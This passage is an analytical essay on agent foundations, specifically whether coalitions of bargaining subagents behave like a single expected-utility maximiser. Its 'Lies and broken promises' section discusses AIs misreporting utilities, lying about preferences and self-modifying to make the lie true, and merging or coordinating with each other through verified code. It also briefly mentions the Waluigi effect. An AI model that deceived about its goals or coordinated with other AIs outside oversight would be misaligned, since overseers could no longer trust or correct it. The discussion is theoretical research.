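Ngo's coalitional agency hypothesis is that expected-utility maximisers would in many cases arrive at something like this combination of market, auction and vote if they could bargain ideally over how to make decisions. If it is true, we could treat the market prices as the whole agent's beliefs and the result of the vote as its goals. Ngo cites work by Andrew Critch as partial support. Critch showed that maximisers with different beliefs should bet their influence over the joint agent on their disagreements, so that those whose predictions come true gain power. This result supports the market, but not the auction or the vote.

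A commenter on Ngo's proposal argued that requiring incentive compatibility excludes almost nothing. If participants in a procedure would lie, a designer can add a go-between that asks each participant for the truth and then tells whatever lie serves that participant best. Each participant now does best by being honest with the go-between, and the outcome is the same as before. Economists call this the revelation principle. Ngo's requirement can still matter in practice, because the go-between would have to work out the best lies, but it is too weak to single out one kind of agent.

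### Telling coalitions from other systems

Many systems have several parts without being coalitions. In an ensemble, for example, a program averages several models' predictions about the same question. The models have no separate aims, and they can't change their answers to gain influence. Wyeth similarly finds the simple decision trees that make up a random forest more like neurons than like ideologies with values.

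A mixture-of-experts network is a neural network with many blocks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of input to a few of them. A single training objective shapes the router and all the experts, and the experts do not negotiate. Wyeth cited the apparent poor value of this design as evidence against coalitions. Developers of strong language models, including DeepSeek, have since used it heavily, but this does not support Ngo's view, because the experts are not subagents in his sense.

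A team of separate AI agents is closer to a coalition. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents taking on work in shared codebases and markets, where they increasingly deal with each other. These agents can have different aims and bargain over them, but this alone does not make them one larger agent. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the general theory of agency, sets a demanding standard for when a collective is itself an agent. The collective must renew the conditions that hold it together, have its own standard of what keeps it viable, and sense and control things in ways that its members' agency does not fully explain.

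Ngo acknowledges that his basic idea goes back to Marvin Minsky's 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as made up of simple processes that have no minds of their own. The important subagents in Ngo's account are much more sophisticated. He thinks almost any description that fits them would also have to fit a whole human being. He also adds the theory of bargaining and incentives.

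According to a personal communication reported in *Notes on Compositional Agency*, Ngo also holds that a subagent must have situational awareness, meaning that it responds strategically to its place in the wider world. A thermostat has no parts that meet this criterion. Even a heater set to 21 degrees and an air conditioner set to 19 in the same room will run against each other indefinitely, because neither can represent the other and offer it a deal. A simple chess program has no subagents either. Its scoring formula may give points for both captured pieces and the safety of the king, but these are terms in a sum and can't act to increase their own weight.

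A person is plausibly a coalitional agent. Ngo argues that inner conflicts are hard to describe without attributing some awareness of the situation to the person's parts, though this shows only that the description is useful. Companies are the clearest case, since their departments and employees are plainly agents with their own interests. Ngo admits that one could describe a company as a set of contracts between individuals, but says this would make it hard to understand events like a political battle over personnel policy.

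A company's goals may have little to do with those of its members. *Notes on Compositional Agency* conjectures that groups of more than about a thousand people can't communicate well enough to share complex values, so they fall back on the one aim everybody can take for granted, keeping the group in existence. If this is right, a large coalition might have a goal that its members would not have voted for.

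### Where the division into subagents ends

Wyeth worried that the division into subagents might never end. Ngo replied that it ends with narrow, short-lived utility maximisers, such as a subagent that picks up a cup or one that recognises shapes in the visual field. A planner that looks only a second ahead differs little from a rule of thumb.

This stops the regress, but the cup subagent does not respond strategically to its place in the world, so it isn't a subagent by the criterion of situational awareness. *Coalitional agency* concedes that the assumption of situational awareness becomes less plausible at lower levels. One could instead treat agency as a matter of degree, with every agent made of parts slightly less agent-like than itself. *Notes on Compositional Agency* attributes a view like this to the biologist Michael Levin. This view avoids both the infinite regress and the need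 for a sharp boundary, but it makes the claim that all agents are coalitions much weaker than it seems.

Ngo's answer also narrows his claim to agents that must invent new concepts, so the chess program and MC-AIXI-CTW no longer count against it. Wyeth makes another point that is harder to answer: citing the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, he observes that a kidney looks less like an agent than its cells do. Similarly, transistors are not agents, and neither is the computing cluster they make up, but the language model running on the cluster may be one. Agency can therefore disappear at one level and reappear at another. Ngo hopes for a scale-free theory that applies in the same way to subagents, people, companies and countries, and that theory would have to explain these gaps.

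### Mathematical models of agents made of agents

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, called for such a theory in *Hierarchical Agency*. He wants the same type of mathematical object at every level, so that when agents combine, the result is again an agent and not, say, a contract. The theory should represent beliefs and goals and be able to describe conflicts between levels, such as a company that becomes more capable at the expense of its employees. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work, he counts a group as an agent if attributing beliefs and desires to it helps predict what it does, which is often true of a corporation and rarely true of a crowd in a shopping centre.

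A commenter responded with a toy model in which two players can each act with a purpose even though the pair does not. Each player chooses heads, tails or a coin toss. If both choose the toss, each may have a good reason to do so if it believes the other will adapt to its choice. But no utility function makes two tosses the uniquely best joint choice, because choosing some particular pair of faces outright would always be at least as good.

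#### Pooling probability distributions

Ngo himself is a co-author of the most developed model. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. As in active inference, the distribution expresses both what the agent expects and what it favours. The utility of an outcome is the logarithm of its probability, which is also the quantity that the usual training of language models maximises. If subagent $i$ has the distribution $P_i$ and the weight $\beta_i$, and the weights add up to 1, the coalition has the distribution

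$$P(o)=\frac{1}{Z}\prod_i P_i(o)^{\beta_i}$$

where $Z$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This rule, called logarithmic pooling, multiplies the subagents' probabilities instead of averaging them. An outcome that one subagent considers almost impossible therefore gets a low probability even if another likes it. The result is again a probability distribution, so the model meets Kulveit's demand for the same type of object at every level.

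A subagent benefits from the coalition if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two subagents with equal weights are choosing a holiday.

| | Mountains | Beach | Lake | Expected utility for each subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent 1 alone | 20% | 1% | 79% | −0.55 |
| Subagent 2 alone | 1% | 20% | 79% | −0.55 |
| Logarithmic pool | 5% | 5% | 90% | −0.53 |
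| Plain average | 10.5% | 10.5% | 79% | −0.84 |

Both subagents gain slightly from the logarithmic pool but lose from the plain average. The logarithmic pool helps them because it shifts probability to the lake, which both favour.

Lee and colleagues prove that such a gain for every member is possible whenever there are at least three outcomes, and impossible with only two. With plain averaging it is always impossible. In the case of two subagents, averaging amounts to choosing one of them at random as dictator, so subagent 1 can gain only if it scores better when subagent 2 dictates than when subagent 1 does. No distribution fits subagent 2's choices better than its own, so subagent 2 must be more decided than subagent 1. But for subagent 2 to gain as well, the same reasoning requires subagent 1 to be more decided than subagent 2, which is a contradiction.

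This result is a problem for Ngo's voting proposal, because a random ballot also amounts to a random dictatorship unless the subagents first agree on a compromise. Ngo had told Wyeth that choosing a leader at random is a very poor bargain.

Lee and colleagues show that any agent in their model can be split into as many different subagents as one likes. Being able to describe a system as a pool of subagents is therefore no evidence that it is a coalition, since a thermostat with random faults can be described the same way. A parent agent can also gain from joining a coalition while one of its own subagents loses. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights produces a coalition that benefits every member.

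The paper applies the model to the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful seems to make a hostile persona easier to elicit. In the model, if a benevolent subagent is given more weight while the overall behaviour stays nearly the same, an opposed subagent can need more weight to compensate. Lee and colleagues caution that their personas are components of a probability model and need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a real network.

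The model does not establish the coalitional agency hypothesis. Its agents choose at random according to their distributions, whereas an expected-utility maximiser would always take its favourite option. If subagent 1 could do that by itself, it would go to the lake every time, for a utility of −0.24, and would have nothing to gain from the coalition. The model also includes no bargaining, because the weights are given in advance.

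#### Testing whether a group is one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, formalise a test like Kulveit's. A group counts as an agent to the extent that one can predict its behaviour, including its response to changes, by treating it as a single agent with a utility function. One of their examples is a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic learns only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part has reward as its objective, but they prove that the pair behaves like a single agent that maximises reward.

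They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and measured how well a model that treats each country as one agent predicts the new pollution levels. The baseline prediction is that pollution levels stay the same.

| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
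| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (voters pay for the costs they impose on others) | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Median of the citizens' proposals | 0.14 | 1.25 |
| Random dictator | 5.08 | 4.65 |

The countries act almost like single agents under the first two rules, but not under a random dictator. Part of this failure may be due to the difficulty of predicting a random draw. Still, a random dictatorship gives citizens no reason to lie, so incentive compatibility does not guarantee that the group will behave like an agent. If Ngo wants the whole coalition to have beliefs and goals, he needs a further condition.

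#### When will subagents merge?

Ngo asked what kind of coalition subagents would agree on if they could bargain over its structure. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) studies a version of this question in which players repeatedly make binding agreements to merge. The answer depends largely on how they share the gains. If they divide the long-term gains from an agreement instead of the gains in each period, and merging benefits them in the long run, all *n* players end up in one coalition within *n* − 1 moves. But the model has no private information, no mistakes and no changes in the environment. Ngo wants a coalition for situations that nobody foresaw, so his subagents would need one least under these conditions.

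Two other papers deal with narrower problems. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) gives conditions under which several active-inference agents form a larger one, whose internal state includes the channels between them. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) concerns AI agents made of several language-model components. Making each component's probabilities consistent does not make the whole system's probabilities consistent, and Ngo's internal market would have to correct this.

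### What Ngo has yet to specify

Nobody has combined the market, the auction and the vote into one working agent. Ngo does not specify whether or how wealth earned by good predictions should affect a subagent's votes, or who decides whether a disagreement is about facts or values. He has no method for finding the subagents in a trained neural network. He describes how existing subagents with different concepts could decide together, but not how a coalition invents a new concept, although he criticises single-planner theories for failing to explain this.

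Another open problem is how a coalition stays efficient as it grows. *Coalitional agency* mentions the economist Robin Hanson's idea of organisational rot, in which an organisation's divisions become so entangled that it no longer works well. Ngo worries that coalitional agency makes this more likely by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. The agent could give each subagent a clearly bounded area of responsibility. It could also reorganise its subagents from time to time, but they would have to trust that a reorganisation served their interests.

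These gaps make premise 2 hard to test. A coalition that decides by random ballot and one that divides up responsibilities could behave very differently, even with the same subagents and unlimited computing power. Ngo would have to specify coalitional agents' decision procedure and their subagents' goals before anyone could prove that these agents converge with AIXI.

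## Whether a coalition comes to act like a single expected-utility maximiser

Ngo leaves open whether AIXI and a coalition would behave the same way, work alike internally or do equally well at the limit. These similarities don't always occur together. The father's timetable and pushchair subagents could argue about every journey and still book the same trains as a single planner, so their behaviour would match the planner's but their structure would not. Two planners could also do equally well while taking different trains, if the trains were equally good.

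Ngo denied that the coalitional view is only a claim about structure, so premise 2 is mainly about behaviour or about the value an agent attains. AIXI has a single score but a coalition has one for each subagent, so a coalition's closest equivalent to a highest score is the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes at which no subagent can gain without another losing.

To coincide with AIXI, a coalition must at least act like some expected-utility maximiser. This isn't enough, since AIXI also has a universal prior and there are many universal priors. But if a perfect coalition doesn't act like any expected-utility maximiser, premise 2 is false.

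### Harsanyi's theorem

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles obey four axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Three of the axioms are that the person can compare any two gambles, that their preferences aren't circular, and that small enough changes in probability don't reverse a clear preference. The fourth is the independence axiom. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains it, if one prospect is better than another, adding a chance of a third prospect to both does not change which is better. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee should also prefer a 50% chance of tea to a 50% chance of coffee, if both gambles otherwise give water.

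The economist John Harsanyi applied this theory to groups. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, trace the idea to two papers, from 1953 and 1955. The second contains the result that economists now call the Social Aggregation Theorem. Suppose that every member of a group obeys the four axioms, that the group obeys them too, and that the group respects unanimous preferences among its members. Then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, apart from a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

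$$U=w_1u_1+w_2u_2+\cdots+w_nu_n$$

In the shipping company's AI, the profit and safety subagents each value their compromise plan at 0.7, their own favourite plan at 1 and the other's favourite at 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the compromise scores 0.7 and each favourite scores 0.5. The compromise scores highest as long as both weights are below 0.7.

Harsanyi used the theorem to argue for utilitarianism, and Mongin (1994) discusses objections to this use from Amartya Sen and others. These objections matter less here because subagents don't need a moral theory. But the theorem leaves the weights open. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, and multiplying one subagent's utilities by ten while dividing its weight by ten leaves the weighted sum unchanged. The subagents therefore have to bargain over the weights.

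The LessWrong post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to a hypothetical AI that acts on behalf of all humanity. Many people dislike the idea of adding up everyone's utilities, often because someone with enormous utilities could then claim all the resources. The post warns that any alternative can lead the AI to make a choice that is bad for everyone.

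If the same holds for subagents, they have a strong reason to merge into a maximiser of a weighted sum of their utilities. But Harsanyi assumed that the group obeys the axioms, which premise 2 needs to establish. His theorem therefore only determines which maximisers a coalition could become if it became one.

### The argument from the Pareto frontier

A commenter on Ngo's 2025 proposal offered an argument that would fill this gap. Suppose two AIs are considering a merger, and each calculates the utility it expects from each possible merged agent. If both would do better with a different merged agent than the one they are considering, they will switch to it, so they will end up on the Pareto frontier, though they may have to bargain over which point. The commenter claimed that any agent on the frontier is an expected-utility maximiser.

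We can see why by plotting each available option as a point on a graph, with one AI's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis. The AIs can reach any point on the straight line between two options by tossing a suitably weighted coin to choose between them, so the region of attainable points has no dents. This means that through each point on the region's edge, we can draw a straight line that doesn't cut into the region. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights, and the point achieves the highest weighted sum of the two expected utilities for those weights.

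So an efficient coalition has to use the same exchange rate everywhere. Suppose the profit subagent and the safety subagent run different departments of the shipping company. One department spends 3 million a year on a measure that prevents one accident, while the other refuses a measure that would prevent one for 1 million. If the company dropped the first measure and adopted the second, it would have the same number of accidents and an extra 2 million, so the profit subagent would gain and the safety subagent would lose nothing. Once the coalition has made every such swap, it trades money against accidents at one rate, as a single maximiser would.

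Ngo replied that the subagents often can't reach the frontier. His example is a married couple who each take charge of some decisions. If they haven't had a chance to talk, their decisions may clash, which is inefficient. Making one spouse a dictator who gives proper weight to the other's wishes would be efficient, but the other spouse would object because a dictator has no reason to keep giving them that weight. Each would rather keep some power, even if that leads to some bad decisions. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiencies of democracy for the same reason. He considers only mergers that one could build out of the existing agents, and he concludes that these agents need a standard of rationality other than Pareto optimality.

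This is a good reason to expect real coalitions to differ from single maximisers. It is compatible with premise 2, because the obstacle is that the spouses can't communicate fully or trust each other. Perfect agents that could do both would reach the frontier.

### Fairness and the independence axiom

A more basic objection applies even to agents that trust each other completely. Suppose two subagents have one cake that they can't cut, and each values getting it at 1 and not getting it at 0. If they can't agree, neither gets anything. Wyeth had suggested that a truly coalitional agent might use Nash bargaining, in which the parties choose the option with the highest product of their gains, each measured against having no agreement.

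Giving the cake to either subagent produces gains of 1 and 0, with a product of 0. If they toss a coin for it, each has an expected gain of 0.5, and the product is 0.25. The coalition therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to either certain award. An expected-utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it values a gamble at the average value of the possible outcomes, which can't exceed the value of the best one.

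The preference violates independence. The coalition is indifferent between giving the cake to the first subagent and giving it to the second. Mixing each option half and half with giving the cake to the second subagent turns the first option into a coin toss, with a product of 0.25, and leaves the second a certain award, with a product of 0, so the coalition is no longer indifferent.

An equal-weight maximiser could also toss the coin, since it is indifferent to who gets the cake. But if the toss lowers each subagent's expected utility by 0.01, the Nash coalition will still toss the coin (0.49 × 0.49 is about 0.24), while the maximiser will give the cake to one subagent.

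The economist Peter Diamond raised essentially this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Harsanyi answered that a society should be at least as rational as its members, so it must obey independence too. Similarly, one of Garrabrant's critics on LessWrong argued that a group can have good practical reasons to follow a rule like Nash bargaining, but that the rule should be called an institution and not the group's preferences. This is partly a dispute about words. A forecaster who treated the coalition as a single maximiser would be wrong about whether it will pay for the coin, whatever the rule is called.

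#### Does the cake example prove too much?

Ngo used a similar example in 2025. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each want as much cake as possible and value every additional cake equally. If they merge into an agent that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, it will give all the cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or be indifferent to how the cake is divided. Ngo finds all three outcomes unsatisfactory. The third is fragile, because the smallest incentive could lead the merged agent to give everything to one of them.

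A commenter replied that agents with these preferences should welcome the third option. Suppose Alice and Bob have 12 coins between them. Supplying a cake will cost 2 coins for one of them and 3 for the other, but they don't yet know which of them will be which. If they divide the coins equally, each will get either 3 cakes or 2, an average of 2.5. If they merge into an indifferent maximiser, it will spend everything on whoever is cheaper to supply, so each has a half chance of 6 cakes, an average of 3. Merging gives both a higher average, although one of them will get nothing.

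Ngo agreed, but said that the deal fails once the bargaining is less than ideal. Alice and Bob have an incentive to lie about how hard they are to supply, and whoever discovers that they will get no cake has an incentive to leave. An outsider could also manipulate the merged agent, for instance by selling it cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them. In Ngo's view, these problems indicate that something is missing from expected-utility theory, which treats them as messy details. For premise 2, however, it matters whether the problems would remain at the limit, and the example gives no reason to think they would.

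#### Alice and Bob choose a city

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who studies the foundations of agency, uses a different example to argue against independence in *Geometric rationality is not VNM rational* ("VNM" stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern). Alice and Bob are a married couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, but Bob prefers Boston more strongly, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But they think there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California, which he would love and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. Since Bob will probably get what he wants, they agree to move to Atlanta if the offer doesn't come.

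Garrabrant gives no utilities, but Nash bargaining produces this pattern if, for example, Alice values Atlanta at 0.6 and the other two cities at 0.4 each, and Bob values Atlanta at 0.1, Boston at 0.4 and California at 1.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Boston | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
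| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.35 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta in a direct choice, but prefer Atlanta to Boston as a fallback for California. They violate the independence axiom, and Garrabrant thinks they are right to, because they care about fairness across all the ways their lives might have gone.

Another commenter suggested saving expected-utility theory by giving the couple a utility function that takes the job offer into account, so that "Atlanta after no offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never a chance of an offer". This works for any one case, but if the chance of an offer had been only 10%, the same couple would have chosen Boston as their fallback. The outcome would therefore also need to include how likely the offer was beforehand, and a utility function that depends on probabilities no longer separates beliefs from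 goals.

The standard argument for independence is that people who violate it can be exploited. Suppose Alice and Bob have planned on Boston as their fallback but would pay a penny to change it to Atlanta. If the offer then failed to arrive and they reconsidered, they would pay another penny to change back to Boston, leaving them with their original plan and two pence poorer.

*On The Independence Axiom* traces the best version of this argument to a 1988 result by the economist Peter Hammond. He showed that an agent must obey independence if it carries out its plans and, at every stage, considers only what is still possible. The post points out that carrying out plans is enough to prevent the exploitation. Alice and Bob can refuse the second trade because they have already settled on Atlanta, even though California is no longer possible. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute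 choice.

The couple could also avoid paying the two pennies by predicting that they would switch to Boston and choosing Boston from the start. But they would end up with a plan that they consider slightly worse (0.35 against 0.36).

Resolute choice lets a coalition violate independence without being foolish, but only if its members keep promises that have turned out badly for them. After losing the job, for example, Bob has to go to Atlanta, where he gets 0.1, even though he would get 0.4 in Boston.

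#### One agreement or many

Garrabrant's couple are consistent with the argument from the Pareto frontier, though their case looks like a counterexample. Their complete plan, to take California if possible and Atlanta otherwise, is on the frontier. It is also the best plan for a single maximiser that gives Alice's utility a weight of about 65% and Bob's about 35%. If California had never been an option, Nash bargaining would have given them equal weights, and a maximiser with those weights prefers Boston.

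The bargain therefore determines the weights, which then stay fixed for everything it covers. If Alice and Bob could agree once on what to do in every possible situation for the rest of their lives, an observer could treat them from then on as one maximiser. A tie such as the uncuttable cake might still require a coin toss. If they bargain over each decision as it comes up, their weights will keep changing and no single utility function will fit their choices.

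This supports premise 2 as a claim about behaviour. Only an agent with enormous foresight could make an agreement that covers every situation, and Ngo wants subagents to bargain over procedures because they lack this foresight. His account implies that coalitions should come to resemble single maximisers as their foresight improves, and he says this himself.

### Would the subagents choose a leader at random?

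Wyeth also objected that coalitions based on Nash bargaining would be unstable, because the subagents might pick a leader at random, which would make the whole agent an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. Ngo replied, "Randomly choosing a leader is very far from the Pareto frontier!"

Who is right depends on how much the subagents value additional resources. Suppose two subagents can divide the cake after all, or can draw lots for a leader who would take all of it. If the value of a share is its square root, half a cake is worth about 0.71 to each, while an even chance of a whole cake is worth only 0.5, so they should split it. If value is proportional to the share, they lose nothing by drawing for a leader. If the value of a share is its square, half a cake is worth only 0.25, and they should prefer the draw.

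| Value of a share *x* | Each subagent's utility from an even split | Each subagent's expected utility from a random leader |
|---|---|---|
| √*x* | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| *x* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| *x*² | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Ngo's answer is correct for subagents with diminishing returns, which is probably the usual case. The commenter who argued from the Pareto frontier also expected realistic agents to have more complicated preferences than simply wanting cake. The frontier would then usually be curved, and the merged agent would rarely need to toss a coin.

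However, a single maximiser with equal weights would also choose an even split, because two utilities of 0.71 have a higher sum than utilities of 1 and 0. The loss comes from choosing a leader who ignores the other subagent. The subagents would avoid it by appointing a leader with a duty to weight them equally, if they could enforce that duty.

The loss also depends on how much each draw decides. If the subagents cut the cake into 100 slices and drew a new leader for each slice, each would usually get close to half the cake. Their expected utility would be about 0.706, almost the same as from an even split. Ngo lists choosing different subagents at random for different decisions as one procedure a coalition might use, but it is a poor one for a single high-stakes decision.

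### Subagents with different beliefs

The arguments so far assume that the subagents agree about the probabilities. If they don't, Harsanyi's result no longer holds. Suppose two subagents can share a prize worth 1, getting 0.5 each, or bet it on tomorrow's weather. The first gets the prize if it rains and the second gets it if it's dry, but the bookmaker keeps 10%. The first is 90% sure of rain and the second is 90% sure that it will be dry, so each expects 0.81 from the bet and both prefer it to sharing.

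No single maximiser with fixed weights would choose the bet. If it gave the subagents equal weight, the bet would shrink the prize from 1 to 0.9 whatever the weather. If it favoured one of them, it would give that subagent the whole prize. The subagents agree only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the weather. Economists call this spurious unanimity, and they have proved that when people differ in both beliefs and tastes, one generally can't combine them into a single maximiser that respects their unanimous preferences.

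Critch's result, that such subagents should bet their influence on their disagreements, comes from a framework called negotiable reinforcement learning. Each subagent judges a joint plan by its own probabilities, so it gains by trading influence in futures that it considers unlikely for influence in those that it considers likely. If subagent *i* starts with a share $w_i$ of the influence and gives the observed history *h* a probability of $P_i(h)$, its share after that history is

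$$w_i(h)=\frac{w_iP_i(h)}{\sum_j w_jP_j(h)}$$

Suppose A and B start with equal shares of influence, and each day A gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B gives it 0.5. The event occurs on eight of the first ten days. A gave this particular sequence a probability of 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, and B gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. A now has 87% of the influence and B has 13%.

These are exactly the shares that Bayes' rule would give, as with the money in Ngo's internal prediction market, but here they are weights on the subagents' goals. If A cares about profit and B about safety, the company's AI now gives profit much more weight than it did ten days ago, even though it has learned only how often some event happens. An ordinary Bayesian would update its beliefs on that evidence and keep the same utility function.

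One can still describe this coalition as a single maximiser if its utility function can depend on what it has observed. Its beliefs are the average of the subagents' beliefs, weighted by their original shares, and its goals after any history are the average of their goals, weighted by their current shares. This description predicts the coalition's choices exactly, including its willingness to bet on the weather. Such an agent is strange, but it is closer to AIXI than a coalition that no utility function can describe would be.

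Over time, the coalition may come to act more like a single maximiser. If the event keeps happening 80% of the time and B sticks to its estimate of 0.5, B's share after 100 days is about one in 235 million, and the coalition is in effect a single maximiser with A's goals. If B instead starts with no idea of how often the event happens and learns from experience, its share after 100 days is still about 9%. If both learn equally well, their shares level off, and the coalition becomes a maximiser with fairly stable weights.

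All these outcomes are consistent with premise 2, but the final agent's goals depend on which subagents predicted well. A subagent that cares about safety can lose influence because it predicted the weather badly, even if its concern for safety was sensible. Theorists who begin with AIXI take its goal as given, so they would have no reason to expect this.

#### Logical induction

Logical induction (also called Garrabrant induction), on which Ngo models his internal market, is a more general example of many partial experts coming to resemble one reasoner. Its traders are simple programs that bet on claims, including unproved mathematical ones, and a contract on a claim pays 1 if the claim is true. At first the prices can contradict each other. Suppose the market prices a claim at 0.6 and its negation at 0.5. Exactly one of them is true, so a trader can sell both contracts for 1.1, pay out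 1 and keep 0.1. The market sets its prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits from limited risk, which gradually eliminates such opportunities.

In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability. Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that the limiting prices give every sequence of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a universal prior gives it. This is the closest existing result to the belief half of premise 2, because it shows that a market of limited traders, none of which has a complete model of the world, ends up with probabilities comparable to those of Solomonoff induction.

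Logical induction also supports Ngo's other premises, because its prices at any finite time may still contradict each other, and there is no general guarantee of how soon they will stop. But it is only a theory of belief. Its traders all want money, so the result does not show that subagents with conflicting goals would converge.

### Lies and broken promises

Convergence has so far required subagents to be honest and keep their word, and both are hard to ensure. Suppose the shipping company's AI adds up the utilities its subagents report. Each subagent values the compromise at 0.7, for a total of 1.4. If the safety subagent reports that it values its favourite plan at 1.5 instead of its true value of 1, the AI picks that plan and the safety subagent gains 0.3. Nobody can refute the report from the numbers alone, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary.

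In the mailing-list message *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) compared AIs to companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss opportunities because each knows things that the other doesn't. Companies that merge avoid some of these problems, but it becomes harder to make sure that the merged company's managers serve its owners. Dai suggested that merging could be much more attractive for AIs, since they could build a third AI to pursue their joint aims.

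Tim Freeman proposed a way for one AI to prove to another what code it is running. Both AIs watch the construction of a new machine and check that it runs that code. The first AI then hands all its resources to the new machine and shuts down. Dai adapted this for mergers. The two AIs bargain until they agree on the code for a joint successor, build it with both supervising, and then both shut down, so neither can break the agreement afterwards. Dai called this secure joint construction and raised it in 2025 as an answer to Ngo.

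Ngo thinks a merger works only if the AIs' code contains explicit utility functions, which they could then combine. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the other AI can verify every weight without learning its goals. He also thinks an AI could lie about its preferences and then modify itself to make the lie true. For example, to get more cake from the merger, it could claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then modify itself so that it does.

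Dai answered that the AIs could base the merger on historical records, such as how each was trained, and that a superintelligent AI would probably have a good idea of the other's real goals anyway. Ngo doubted this, because an AI that is better at detecting deception would face one that is also better at deceiving. Another commenter thought AIs might deliberately make their inner workings verifiable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies alone so that a spy could report that a suspected attack was a false alarm.

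*Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* says that AIs will probably be able to merge by combining their utility functions, and that AIs that can't may be at a disadvantage. A common reply is that AIs may not have explicit utility functions, in which case merging would be about as hard for them as for people. Those who still expect mergers respond that AIs will eventually acquire explicit utility functions because these make coordination easier, or that AIs without them will still find ways to build successors that embody a compromise. None of this has happened yet, and coordination among AIs is likely to increase gradually.

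Agents can also make credible promises without merging. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that play this game after reading each other's source code. One such program cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. A theorem of logic implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate. The programs don't need to be identical, so two different agents can rely on each other without merging.

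Dai conjectured that AIs could achieve the same things by reading each other's code as by merging. If something like this is true and verification is perfect, an outside observer would see the same decisions whether the subagents kept negotiating or built a single successor. Premise 2 would then describe the coalition's behaviour correctly, but not its structure.

Unlike separate AIs, subagents inside one mind can't watch the construction of a new machine unless that mind can redesign itself, and they may not know where one of them ends and another begins. Ngo's objection about neural networks applies especially strongly to them. Whether it still applies at the limit of optimality depends on whether a perfect agent would understand its own workings. An agent that is part of the world it reasons about may never understand itself completely.

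### What competition does to coalitions

Even if subagents could either merge or stay separate, evolution, training or competition might favour one arrangement over the other. Wyeth thinks these pressures favour unity, as in the Portuguese man o' war, whose members function as parts of one organism and can't survive alone. He argues that close cooperation between equals is unstable in biology.

The man o' war has a good explanation for this, but it doesn't apply to all coalitions. The organisms in a man o' war all grow from a single fertilised egg, so they share the same genes, and they live or die together. None of them can benefit by exploiting the others. A commenter on Ngo's proposal made the same point about evolved animals in general. The parts of one body succeed or fail together, whereas members of a community have partly separate fates and so have reasons to compete. Another commenter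 expected cooperation to extend about as far as selection acts on a group as a whole, as it does with ants in a colony.

By this reasoning, how people train an AI system matters a great deal. If a single score determines every change to a neural network, training tends to weaken any part that lowers the score in pursuit of its own ends, which favours Wyeth's gears. A part whose private aims don't affect the score could still survive, but so far it would have had little chance to bargain over anything important. If each subagent has its own wealth and reward, as in Ngo's auction, each can gain or lose separately, so the subagents should remain negotiators for longer.

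Ngo counters that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind. This argument concerns competition between whole agents, which would allow coalitions in general to survive even though individual ones are fragile. One reader objected that democracies have been dominant only since about the eighteenth century, and expected dictatorships to return once AI can do most human work, because rulers will no longer depend on their citizens' labour.

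Ngo himself has described a further advantage of having a single ruler or a simple goal, which is that it makes merging with others easier. Companies can merge easily because they all aim at something close to shareholder value. Royal marriages could unite countries, as in Spain, because a royal family's interests were much simpler than those of its subjects. If a small council ended up deciding how the most powerful AI systems are used, a dictator could join in exchange for a seat, while a democracy might be divided over whether to give its current leader so much power. He thinks the ease of merging depends more on how easily others can understand an agent's goals than on whether the agent maximises expected utility.

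Dai worries that this will pressure other agents, including people, to turn themselves into simple maximisers before they understand what they value. Ngo is more optimistic. He points out that most existing agents don't want simpler goals, so they have a reason to limit this kind of competition, and that the universe has enough resources for many agents to gain from cooperating.

The analogy with countries also doesn't explain why dictatorships fall behind. If they fall behind because their citizens have no reason to work hard or tell the truth, coalitions might keep their advantage however capable the subagents become. But if the problem is that nobody can stop a dictator from carrying out a bad plan, the advantage shrinks as the dictator's plans improve. Only the second explanation fits premise 1, since a ruler who had already considered everything an opposition might say would lose nothing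 by not having one.

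## When a strong planner can ignore robustness

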